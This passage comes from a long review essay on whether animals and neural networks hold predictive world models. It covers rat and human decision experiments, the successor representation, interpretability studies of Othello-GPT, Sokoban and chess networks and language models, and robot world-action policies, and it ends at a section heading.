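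These failures don't show that rats lack a predictive model. A shortcut over new ground requires knowledge of angles and distances, which a transition function need not include. The map of the ring lists which room each door leads to, but nobody could use it to work out where to cut a new door. The rats may also have been too curious or anxious about the new paths to look for food. However, Duvelle and Grieves found that the rats did not generally prefer the neighbouring path that was more likely to lead back to the old route, which makes it less likely that the rats were planning a sensible detour.

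### An unlikely win

If the reward changes only once, each subject makes only one informative choice. *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a *two-step task* that provides many more. On each trial, a person chooses one of two symbols, L or R, and then sees one of two screens, pink or blue. L leads to pink 70 per cent of the time and to blue 30 per cent, and R does the reverse. On each screen, the person chooses between two more symbols, either of which may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

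Suppose someone who has found the screens equally good chooses L, arrives unexpectedly at blue and wins. A learner that only stores a value for each symbol will raise the value of L and tend to choose it again. A planner will raise the value of blue, which R is more likely to reach. If blue goes from 0.5 to 0.6 and pink stays at 0.5, L is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and R is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57. The planner therefore switches to R. The same reasoning gives four predictions:

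| Last trial | Stored values | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | repeat | repeat |
| Usual screen, no win | switch | switch |
| Unusual screen, win | repeat | switch |
| Unusual screen, no win | switch | repeat |

The 17 people in the experiment showed signs of using both stored values and planning. They were more likely to repeat a choice after a win, as expected from stored values, but this effect was larger when the choice had led to its usual screen, as expected from planning. Daw and colleagues estimated where each person fell on a scale from 0 (stored values alone) to 1 (planning alone). The median was 0.39.

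Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that a model-free learner can imitate the planner by treating the last result as a cue and learning a response to each: after a win at blue choose R, after a loss at blue choose L, after a win at pink choose L, and after a loss at pink choose R. These four rules produce the whole "planning" column. The learner can acquire them by trial and error because each response tends to be rewarded, and when choosing, it doesn't need to know where L and R lead.

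This objection is more serious for animals, which often practise for thousands of trials, than for people who have heard the rules and play a few hundred. Researchers can also test whether earlier trials affect the choice, since a planner combines the results of several trials and the four-line table uses only the last. But Akam and colleagues describe a subtler strategy that would pass this test in some versions of the task. The agent keeps a running estimate of which screen is better and makes a fixed choice for each possibility. It represents the state of the task, but it doesn't predict the result of each choice.

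The model-free part of the mixture is also open to doubt. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) found in *Humans Primarily Use Model-Based Inference in the Two-Stage Task* that people given clearer instructions behaved almost entirely like planners. People who misunderstand the task may plan with a false model, which can make their choices look like a mixture of planning and habit.

Results from artificial networks are also hard to interpret. In *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) used a model-free method to train a recurrent network on many rounds of the two-step task. In a recurrent network, activity carries over from each step to the next. The researchers then froze the network's connections, so it could adapt only through its changing activity. Its choices followed the planner's pattern. Training may have produced an internal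 predictor or something closer to the four-line table, and we can't tell which from the pattern of repeats and switches.

*Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) fitted much smaller networks to the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks, including two-step tasks. Networks with one to four units often predicted these choices better than the standard models. This weakens the evidence from scores like 0.39, which place a person between two strategies when the person may be using neither.

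One remedy is to change the transitions as well. In 2021, Akam and colleagues published a version for mice in which the first choices sometimes swapped their usual destinations. After a swap, "win at blue, choose R" is the wrong response. When the researchers silenced the anterior cingulate cortex, an area at the front of the brain, transitions had less effect on the next choice, but the simple effect of reward remained intact. This is evidence that the mice used information about where their choices led.

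### A table of future visits

An agent can also store part of a plan's result. In 1993, Peter Dayan proposed the *successor representation*, which records how often the agent can expect to visit each state in future, with later visits counting for less. The value of state s is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′),

where M(s, s′) is the expected number of discounted visits to s′ after starting in s, and R(s′) is the reward there.

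Suppose a robot always goes from room 1 to room 2 to room 3, where its trip ends. If each step reduces the weight of a visit by a tenth, the table is:

| Starting room | Visits to room 1 | Visits to room 2 | Visits to room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a reward of 10 in room 3 and none elsewhere, room 1 is worth 0.81 × 10, or 8.1. Someone then puts the robot in room 3, where it finds that the reward has fallen to 2. The robot changes one number, R(3), and the value of room 1 immediately becomes 1.62. A learner that stored only the 8.1 would have to walk the route again to correct it.

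In another case, the reward stays at 10 but someone locks the door between rooms 2 and 3. The robot, placed in room 2, learns that its trips now end there and corrects the second row to 0, 1, 0. The first row still contains 0.81, so the robot values room 1 at 8.1, although room 1 is now worth nothing. If someone offers it a choice between a sure reward of 5 and a trip from room 1, it wrongly takes the trip. On the way to room 2, it updates the first row using the second. If it corrects half the error, 0.81 becomes 0.405, the value of room 1 falls to 4.05, and next time the robot takes the sure reward. A robot with a map would only have needed to correct the entry for the locked door.

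The successor representation therefore predicts only the total future visits to each place, and it assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it usually does. If the robot always turned left at a fork and a reward appeared on the right, its table might contain no visits to the right-hand room. The method still explains latent learning well. Ten days of wandering could have given Tolman's rats a table of visits, and one meal would have supplied the missing reward.

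Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) tested people on both kinds of change in *The Successor Representation in Human Reinforcement Learning*. People learned two chains of three states, one ending in a large reward and the other in a small one. They then practised only the later parts of the chains. In one condition the rewards at the two ends had been swapped, and in another the middle states now led to the opposite ends. People then said which first state they preferred, without having revisited either. In both conditions, the better first state was now the one that had originally led to the small reward.

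A planner should reverse its preference equally often whether the reward or the route has changed. An agent that uses only a successor representation should reverse it only when the rewards have swapped, and one that relies on stored values should not reverse it in either condition. People adjusted in both conditions, but more after the change of reward. This suggests that they combine a successor representation with some planning, or that they correct the representation by going over remembered transitions before they choose.

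*Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) compared the same strategies in a maze with frequent detours. Nine rats in a real maze and 18 people in a virtual one had to reach a hidden goal within 45 seconds. The floor had 100 removable squares, and the researchers changed the layout 25 times, running ten trials on each layout. Simulated model-free agents tended to get stuck near the new gaps, while agents with a successor representation learned to avoid dead ends after a few trials. Planning agents generally did best.

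The successor representation best explained the choices in 70 per cent of the human trials and 60 per cent of the rat trials. People's paths also resembled the planner's in early trials on a new layout. These results are good evidence against stored values alone, but weaker evidence against planning, because the planner tested searched its map perfectly. A planner with imperfect memory, or one that searched only a few steps ahead, might also behave like the rats.

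### Looking ahead in the hippocampus

Brain recordings can show what may be a search as it happens. The hippocampus, which is important for memory, contains *place cells*, each most active when the animal is in a particular place. By recording many of them, researchers can work out which place their combined activity indicates, and this is not always where the animal is.

Johnson and Redish (2007) found that when rats paused at a junction, this decoded position ran ahead of them, first along one arm and then along the other. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal Place-Cell Sequences Depict Future Paths to Remembered Goals*, recorded rats in an open arena 2 metres square as they repeatedly returned to a known food well from different places. Before the rats set off, brief sequences of activity traced paths to the well, including from starting points they had not used for that goal before,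 which a list of familiar routes would not easily produce.

To find out whether animals use these sequences, researchers have to disrupt them. Many of them occur during *sharp-wave ripples*, bursts of activity lasting about a tenth of a second. In *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012) interrupted the ripples with electrical pulses while rats learned to alternate between the outer arms of a W-shaped track. These rats made more mistakes than rats that received the pulses slightly later on trips out from the centre, when they had to remember which arm they had visited last, but not on trips back.

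The ripples therefore matter for behaviour, but perhaps because they support memory rather than planning. The pulses stopped every sequence, whether it ran towards a future destination or through a past one. Gillespie and colleagues (2021) found that sequences before a choice reflected places from the rat's past more than the destination it was about to choose. Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2017) found that temporarily inactivating the hippocampus reduced the planning pattern in rats performing a two-step task. This links the hippocampus to planning, but does not show that the sequences are responsible.

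A 2025 finding also complicates the idea that a rat at a junction is comparing its options. In *Left–Right-Alternating Theta Sweeps in Entorhinal–Hippocampal Maps of Space*, Vollan, Gardner and colleagues found that the decoded position regularly swept out to the left and right of a moving rat. The sweeps extended into places the rat had never visited and could not reach, and they continued during dreaming sleep. At a junction, such routine sweeps would cover both arms whether or not the rat was considering them, though they might still supply information for a decision. A stronger test of whether the rat uses the sweeps to choose would be to steer them towards one arm, leave the rest of the activity alone, and see whether the rat's choice changed.

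### Which changes reveal a predictive model

When an agent adjusts to a changed reward on its first attempt, stored values alone explain the behaviour poorly, but a successor representation still explains it well. Experiments are less informative when the reward keeps changing in the same few ways, because a well-trained agent can learn a response to each change.

Changing the route is a better test for a predictive model if the agent discovers the change partway along and then chooses correctly from a starting point it has not revisited. The change should also be new to the agent, which might otherwise rely on a rule learned from earlier changes, and no light or smell should guide it to the goal. The swapped chains in the experiment by Momennejad and colleagues come close to meeting these conditions. Some people in that experiment reversed their preference, which is better evidence for a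 predictive model than any result from the sunburst maze.

A failure to adjust is harder to interpret. A rat may have a model but act from habit, or it may not have tasted the food since its illness. A person may have misunderstood the instructions.

A correct first choice doesn't show when the agent made the prediction. An agent could use a rest to run through remembered moves, correct its stored values and then choose without planning, much as Dreamer 4 improved its policy inside a learned model before it acted. Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014), in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, found evidence of this in people. A distracting task made people less likely to adjust to a changed reward, but a short rest before the choice removed this effect. People seem to have used a model before the choice, so they could then choose using only stored values.

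## Looking inside trained networks

Researchers who study an animal usually have to infer an internal model from how the animal behaves after a change. With an artificial network, they can also record every number inside it and alter any of them during a calculation.

### Reading and editing a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, from the activations of the layer before. This computation depends on *weights*, which change during training and then stay fixed.

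A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a chosen fact from a network's activations. Suppose a network controls the robot in the ring of four rooms, and two of the network's activations, x and y, are always close to (1, 0) in room A, (0, 1) in B, (−1, 0) in C and (0, −1) in D. A probe could calculate x, y, −x and −y, and answer A, B, C or D depending on which is largest. Researchers usually find such a formula by training the probe on many labelled examples, then test it on new ones. A *linear* probe uses only weighted sums. A *nonlinear* probe is itself a small network, so it can read more complicated codes, but it might also compute an answer that the original network never computed. A common check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights and see how much worse it does.

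A successful probe shows that the activations encode the room, but the robot may not use them. A researcher can test whether it does by changing them. When the robot is in B and its goal is D, it normally moves clockwise. The researcher changes the activations from (0, 1), the code for B, to (0, −1), the code for D. If the robot stops, it was using these activations as a record of where it is. If it still moves clockwise, its choice depends on something else.

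Even a robot that stops might be using a lookup table, so to show that it can predict, the researcher has to find a transition function. In this network, that function could be a set of weights that turns (x, y) into (−y, x), because that changes the code for A into the code for B, B into C, C into D and D into A. The network might still apply these weights only after each move, to update its record, like the robot in the dark. To plan, it must apply them before it moves and use the result to choose its move.

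### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for a record of this kind in a network called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT has the design of a small language model, and it continues a list of the squares played so far. Its input did not include the rules or the fact that the squares form a board.

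Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02 per cent when they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

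A nonlinear probe classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network. The researchers then edited the activations until the probe classified one square as a different colour, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors, counting both missing and illegal moves, from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network wasn't just recalling similar positions.

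Linear probes did badly in these experiments, with error rates of at least 20 per cent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the labels were the problem. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Suppose an activation is 1 for the mover's discs and −1 for the opponent's. On Black's turns, 1 means black, but on White's turns it means white. A weighted sum cannot recover the colour, even if it also includes whose turn it is, because what the activation means depends on the turn. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was up to 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with about 75 per cent for black, white and empty. Nanda and colleagues could also change the owner the network recorded for a disc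 by adding the probe's weights for "mine" to the activations.

These results are strong evidence that Othello-GPT has a state representation and uses it, but weaker evidence that it has a predictive model. An experimenter can add an imaginary move to the list and use the probe to read the resulting board from the network. But the network's task is only to find moves that are legal now, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it works out the board after a possible move before outputting that move.

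### Many local rules

Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's internal board does not explain all of its predictions. If the network always computed the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. In the second half of the game, the correct moves often appeared first. By then most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may be able to use simpler rules. Edits to the internal board late in the game still changed the predictions correctly, with an average of only 0.11 errors, so the network still makes some use of it.

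*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and others, which concluded that Othello-GPT uses a "bag of heuristics" instead of a coherent world model. Each heuristic is a rule for one local pattern. One rule might be that if a player has just taken A4 and already holds C4, and the opponent holds B4, then B4 changes owner. A large enough collection of these rules could produce the right board nearly every time.

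This doesn't contradict the probing results, which concern whether the network has a record of the board, not how it works the board out. The rules of Othello are themselves about short lines of discs. A collection of separate rules may have gaps in unusual positions, whereas a general procedure for following a line works everywhere. The successful edits to impossible boards suggest that any gaps are small, at least in the network trained on random games.

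### Good directions from an incoherent map

Gaps had much more serious effects in a study of taxi routes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on journeys through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". One network learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and one from random journeys.

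The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of starting points and destinations 97 per cent of the time. Nearly every turn the three networks predicted was legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection from their activations at least 91 per cent of the time. All three seemed to have learned the map, judging by the tests that Li and colleagues had used before they tried interventions.

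Vafa and colleagues argue that checking one move at a time is too easy a test. In a game they describe, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns are rarely full. The same problem arises in the ring of rooms. If the door between D and A is locked, a robot can move either way from both B and C, so a test of single moves can't show whether a network distinguishes the two rooms. A test of pairs of moves can, because two clockwise moves are possible from B but not from C.

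They therefore used two stricter tests. The first checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, when the destination is also the same. The second checks whether it finds the continuations that are possible after one route but not after another that ends somewhere else. The network trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 out of 1 on the first test and found 20 per cent of the distinguishing continuations on the second. The network trained on random journeys found nearly all of them, but still scored only 0.50 on the first test.

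The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. For the network trained on random journeys, they used 6,400 routes and added false streets only when a route required them. The map still included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Random errors do not explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

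Finally, they sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with a random legal one to see whether the network could still reach the destination. The table shows the percentage of valid routes at each replacement rate.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
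| Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

Unlike the map robot, which could find a new route after a door locked, the first two networks clearly could not reroute. The third coped well with detours even though its implied map was also incoherent, so an incoherent map does not always lead to bad directions. Training probably explains much of the difference, because shortest routes include no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, whereas random journeys include many kinds of detours.

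The researchers built the maps from the networks' directions, rather than finding them inside the networks as one might find the table of transitions in the map robot. The networks may therefore contain nothing that corresponds to the drawings.

### What carries over to a new task

A world model, like a map, is valuable partly because it can be used for tasks its maker never considered. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues based a test on this idea. They train an already trained network a little further on a small amount of data for a new task, then examine how it generalises to new cases. If the network has learned the true state of its world, it should give the same answer for two inputs that lead to the same state, and often different answers for inputs that lead to different states.

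Researchers trained one network on simulated planets orbiting a star. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended only on cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

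This comparison may be somewhat unfair. The orbit of a light planet hardly depends on the planet's mass, but the force on it does, so the network had little chance to learn the masses from the orbits. But the positions do reveal the direction of the force and how it changes along an orbit, and the network did not extend these correctly either. Vafa and colleagues compare the network to the astronomer Kepler, who could predict orbits from their shapes before Newton explained them. Like Kelvin's tide predictor, the network predicts one process well but doesn't contain the quantities needed to answer a different question.

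Networks trained on Othello also did badly when the new tasks depended on the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct whole boards, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. They conclude that the networks mainly group positions by which moves are legal next. That is reasonable for a network trained only to predict legal moves, and it fits the 2023 finding that late in the game, networks sometimes predict moves before they have worked out the board. But further training changes the network, so this test measures how easily it can learn to use information for a new task. A network may hold a nearly complete record of the board, as the probes suggest, and still not rely on it when it learns something new.

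### Plans in a network trained without a model

Othello-GPT and the taxi networks learned to continue lists. Looking ahead is more useful for networks that learn from rewards, especially in a game where mistakes are permanent. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid but cannot pull them, so pushing a box into the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable.

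In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on Sokoban by a model-free method. The network's three layers run three times before each move, and it keeps a grid of activations that matches the squares of the puzzle. After a billion moves of training, it solved 99 per cent of new puzzles from the standard set, while a network with a built-in structure for simulating future moves solved 84 per cent. The first network was trained on puzzles with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent on puzzles with seven.

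Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, arguing that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from limited data and benefit from more time to think. To test whether more time helped, they made the network process the opening picture of a puzzle several times before it could move. This raised its success rate on medium-difficulty puzzles by about 5 per cent. The result suggests planning, but the network may have needed the extra time just to take in a complicated picture.

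In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the internal activity of a network of the same design. For each square, the probes predicted whether the player would later step onto it, and from which direction, and whether the player would push a box off it, and in which direction. They did far better than probes given only the puzzle itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when a route was blocked. When the researchers made the network wait for five moves, the paths became better predictions of what it would later do.

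To test whether the network used these paths, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one. At every step, they edited the activations on the short route to indicate that the player would never go there. They also marked the first step of the long route until the player took it. The player then took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer they edited, compared with about 30 per cent for random edits of similar size. When the player had to push a box along the route, the figures were 56 to 81 per cent, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random edits. The network worked out the rest of the long route itself, so the result is more informative than if the edits had dictated every move.

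The decoded path is only a list of intended moves and doesn't show what would happen after a different move. The network's weights provided evidence that it can predict those outcomes.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found sets of activations that each cover the whole grid and represent one direction. High activity at a square in a "right" set means that a box there will go right. The weights spread this activity one square to the right, where a push would take the box. Other weights start paths at boxes and targets, or allow a path to turn. A wall produces negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases it so another can replace it. If two paths for one box are about equally good, they suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

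Taufeeque and colleagues describe these weights as part of a learned transition model. This seems right, because the weights represent where each push leads and where pushes are impossible, and the network applies them before it moves. Erasing the information that 59 of these sets carried over from earlier steps reduced the success rate by 58 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for 37 sets unrelated to paths. The researchers also used their explanation to improve the network. It had trained only on grids 10 squares wide, but it solved a puzzle 40 squares wide after they strengthened the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4.

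This is the clearest case so far of a network that learned by a model-free method and came to plan with a partial predictive model. Four other separately trained networks had similar mechanisms. However, the network's design made this kind of model easy to learn. It keeps a copy of the grid and applies the same weights to every square, so one small pattern of weights can represent a push to the right anywhere on the grid.

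Researchers also now better understand why extra thinking time helps. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by an overlapping team, found that six extra thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent, mostly on puzzles with long solutions. In puzzles that the network solved only with extra time, it pushed its first box about four moves too early without that time. The network had also learned to gain time by walking in circles before a push it could not undo. Its decoded plan changed 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times.

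### Chess without a search

Most strong chess programs combine a network with a search through thousands of possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to imitate the judgements of a program that searches. The network reached grandmaster-level strength without searching, according to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which describes a similar project. Chess has far too many positions for the network to store an answer for each one, like the table made from the map robot's search, so it had to learn something that works in new positions.

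It might have learned a huge number of patterns, or it might look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied this question in a different network, part of the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They switched off the program's search, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the 22,500 that had one winning move and that the full network solved but a weaker version did not.

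In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, what it computes about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this by *activation patching*, which copies activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another. They changed each position slightly so that the best move was different, then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the original. When that square was the destination of the third move, as h4 is here, the network's preference for the correct first move typically weakened by an amount equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The effect was much smaller for most other squares.

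The researchers also found a part of the network that often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting a single number in this part to zero had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other parts follow the legal moves of knights, bishops or rooks, and seem to help compute what a piece could do after it moves. A probe could identify the best third move with 92 per cent accuracy.

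There is good evidence that this network represents a later move and uses it to choose the present one. It is less clear that the network works out the results of moves one by one. It might have learned that a knight sacrifice and a rook move go together, in which case the square of the rook move would also matter. The parts of the network that follow each piece's legal moves make this less likely, since they resemble components of a transition function. But Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead was especially likely, and their experiments traced one line of play rather than a search among several.

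Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the Leela network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line, though this varied greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on a set of "forgotten" puzzles and reported that preferences learned in training can override the look-ahead. A network can therefore contain a working predictor and not act on its predictions, much as a rat may know what a lever does but press it from habit.

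### Whether intervention tests are circular

Richens and colleagues warn that a common argument based on editing activations may be circular. The argument is that a network has a world model if it behaves appropriately after someone edits its representation of the world. But by the 2024 theorem of Richens and Everitt, an agent that adapts well to a large enough range of changes must have a causal model, so assuming that the network will respond appropriately is almost the same as assuming that it has such a model.

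One reply is that experimenters can test whether a network uses the information decoded from it, instead of assuming that it does. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that a network doesn't always use it. They decoded several facts from the Sokoban network in difficult puzzles and then edited each one. The table gives the probe's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score out of 100, and the percentage of edits that changed the player's move as intended.

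| Fact | Probe's score | Successful edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86 | 49 |
| Direction in which the player will move | 72 | 7 |
| Which box the player will push next | 74 | 6 |
| Which target the player will fill next | 54 | 5 |

The probe for the next box was fairly accurate, yet editing this fact had almost no effect. If intervention tests simply confirmed whatever they assumed, all four facts should have passed. The test for boxes may be too strict, since the network often did not follow an edit that would have trapped a box. When the researchers counted an edit as successful if it could produce any safe alternative direction, the success rate rose to 82 per cent.

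An edit can fail because the network does not use the edited fact, or because the probe has not found how the network stores it. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2025 that the earlier probes had relied partly on activations that were only correlated with the plan. Editing the right activations redirected the player more reliably.

Richens and colleagues also point out that someone has to supply the labels for a probe, so it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, the probe or both. Comparison with untrained networks helps, as does using small probes. Those used by Bush and colleagues had only 160 adjustable numbers each, too few to solve Sokoban puzzles. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might know its world well but plan badly, and that a probe could then find knowledge that isn't evident from its choices.

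### Language models

Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text, so the dispute about them resembles the one about Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues say one side considers this kind of training inherently limiting, and cite a 2020 paper by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller as a philosophical argument for that position. On this view, a model's apparent competence may come from "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that do not reflect the process that produced the text.

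Yuan and Søgaard (2025) defend the world-model interpretation in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, to predict Othello moves. All seven learned similar features of the board, with up to 99 per cent accuracy in a matching test that used no labelled examples. Yuan and Søgaard regard this as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than earlier studies had provided. Their result makes it unlikely that the first finding was a peculiarity of one network, but it is evidence only that the networks record the board, not that they have a predictive model.

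Vafa and colleagues take a position between the two. In 2024, they gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats, with clues such as "Person B is two seats away from Person C". GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fully determined the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. The models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The study still shows that a model can solve the usual form of a problem without keeping a consistent record of what is possible.

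*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, gives evidence of planning in ordinary text. They examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. Before the model began the line, its activations represented possible final words, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

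The model had therefore picked a destination and built a sentence that led to it. It did more than choose one word at a time, but a stored destination is not a transition function, just as the letter D in the map robot's search is not the map. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that such explanations hold only for the particular text examined, whereas an analysis of weights, like their own for Sokoban, applies to every input.

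Many newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Bush and colleagues compare the Sokoban network's changes of plan with the way DeepSeek-R1, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, sometimes corrects mistakes in its written reasoning. A model can use this text to store intermediate results. Asked for a route round the ring, it could write that clockwise from D is blocked, that anticlockwise leads to C, and so on until the route reaches A. If each line correctly gave the result of a possible move, and the model compared the routes before it answered, it would be predicting and planning in the full sense, even if no single pass through the network contained a complete search.

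The written steps might also follow a familiar pattern of explanation and have little influence on the answer. Researchers can test this much as they test activations, by changing a line and letting the model continue. If a false line about the door from C leads to the corresponding wrong route, the model is using what it wrote. This would not show whether the predictions in the text came from a general representation of how rooms and doors work or from thousands of memorized examples. The difference might appear only in a building unlike any in the model's training.

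Othello-GPT has an accurate record of the board that affects its predictions, but it also seems to rely on shortcuts that fail to carry over to new tasks. Bender and Koller's side and Yuan and Søgaard's side can therefore both find support in it. For language models, it is more useful to ask which parts of the world a model can predict, and how far from its training those predictions remain correct, than whether it has a world model at all.

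## Robot policies with and without predicted futures

In 2026, several teams tested whether a robot arm's policy, the network that controls the arm, works better if it predicts what the robot's cameras will see next. Each team trained a network twice, with a single difference, and compared how well the two versions worked. The answer also mattered in practice because predicting video is slow.

### Three designs

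A *vision-language-action policy* turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", into movements. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), engineers start with a network that already links images with text, then train it on robot recordings, using only the recorded actions as the correct answers. In many of these recordings a person operates the robot by remote control, so the policy learns to imitate that person.

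A *world-action model* is built from a video-generating network and trained to predict both the next few images and the robot's next movements. Despite its name, it need not contain a world model in the predictive sense, because its input may not include the action being considered. Without that input, the predicted video shows what usually happens next when somebody performs the task, rather than what a particular movement would do.

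A planner, like the map robot in the ring of rooms, does take a candidate action as an input. *LaLa-World* (2026) gives the example of predicting the results of several movements and choosing the one that would bring a cup closest to its target position.

*Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) points out that a robot cannot act on a predicted video until something turns the images into movements. In a world-action model, another part of the network produces movements that match the images.

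### Predicting a future and then imitating

Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that this kind of prediction does not widen the range of possible behaviour. Suppose a robot arm has to reach past a vase and can pass it on the left or the right. It has learned from recordings of people doing the same task. Before it moves, it draws a future at random: the vase stays upright with probability 0.6 or falls with probability 0.4. It then draws a movement to go with that future. It goes left with probability 0.9 if the predicted vase stays upright, and with probability 0.2 if the predicted vase falls. Its overall chance of going left is

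0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

A robot that predicts nothing could simply go left with probability 0.62, and nobody could tell the two apart by watching them. The same is true for any number of futures. If h is the history, y a future and a an action, the equivalent direct policy is

π(a | h) = Σ p(y | h) p(a | h, y),

where the sum runs over the possible futures. The two policies agree after every history, so they also agree over a whole task. The converse holds too, because any direct policy can count as a world-action model that always predicts the same future, such as a blank screen.

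The vase example also shows how different this is from planning. Four times in ten, the robot predicts that the vase will fall and then makes a movement that matches that prediction, because it has learned to reproduce what people did, and some of them knocked the vase over.

Yu's second result is that, with unlimited data and perfect training, a world-action model and a direct policy that learn from the same recordings will both go left exactly as often as the people recorded did in the same situation. This assumes that the world-action model draws its futures at random. If engineers make it always use the most likely future, it will go left 90 per cent of the time, but a direct policy could copy that too.

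Real training is not perfect, so prediction might still help a network to learn. In these recordings, the uncertainty about which way the arm moved is 0.96 bits, and it falls to 0.57 bits once we know whether the vase fell. The later images therefore contain information about the movement. But a robot that is about to move has not seen those images, and its own predictions of them may be wrong. Yu's proof does not show whether the benefit of this information outweighs the harm from wrong predictions in practice.

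### What a chosen action would cause

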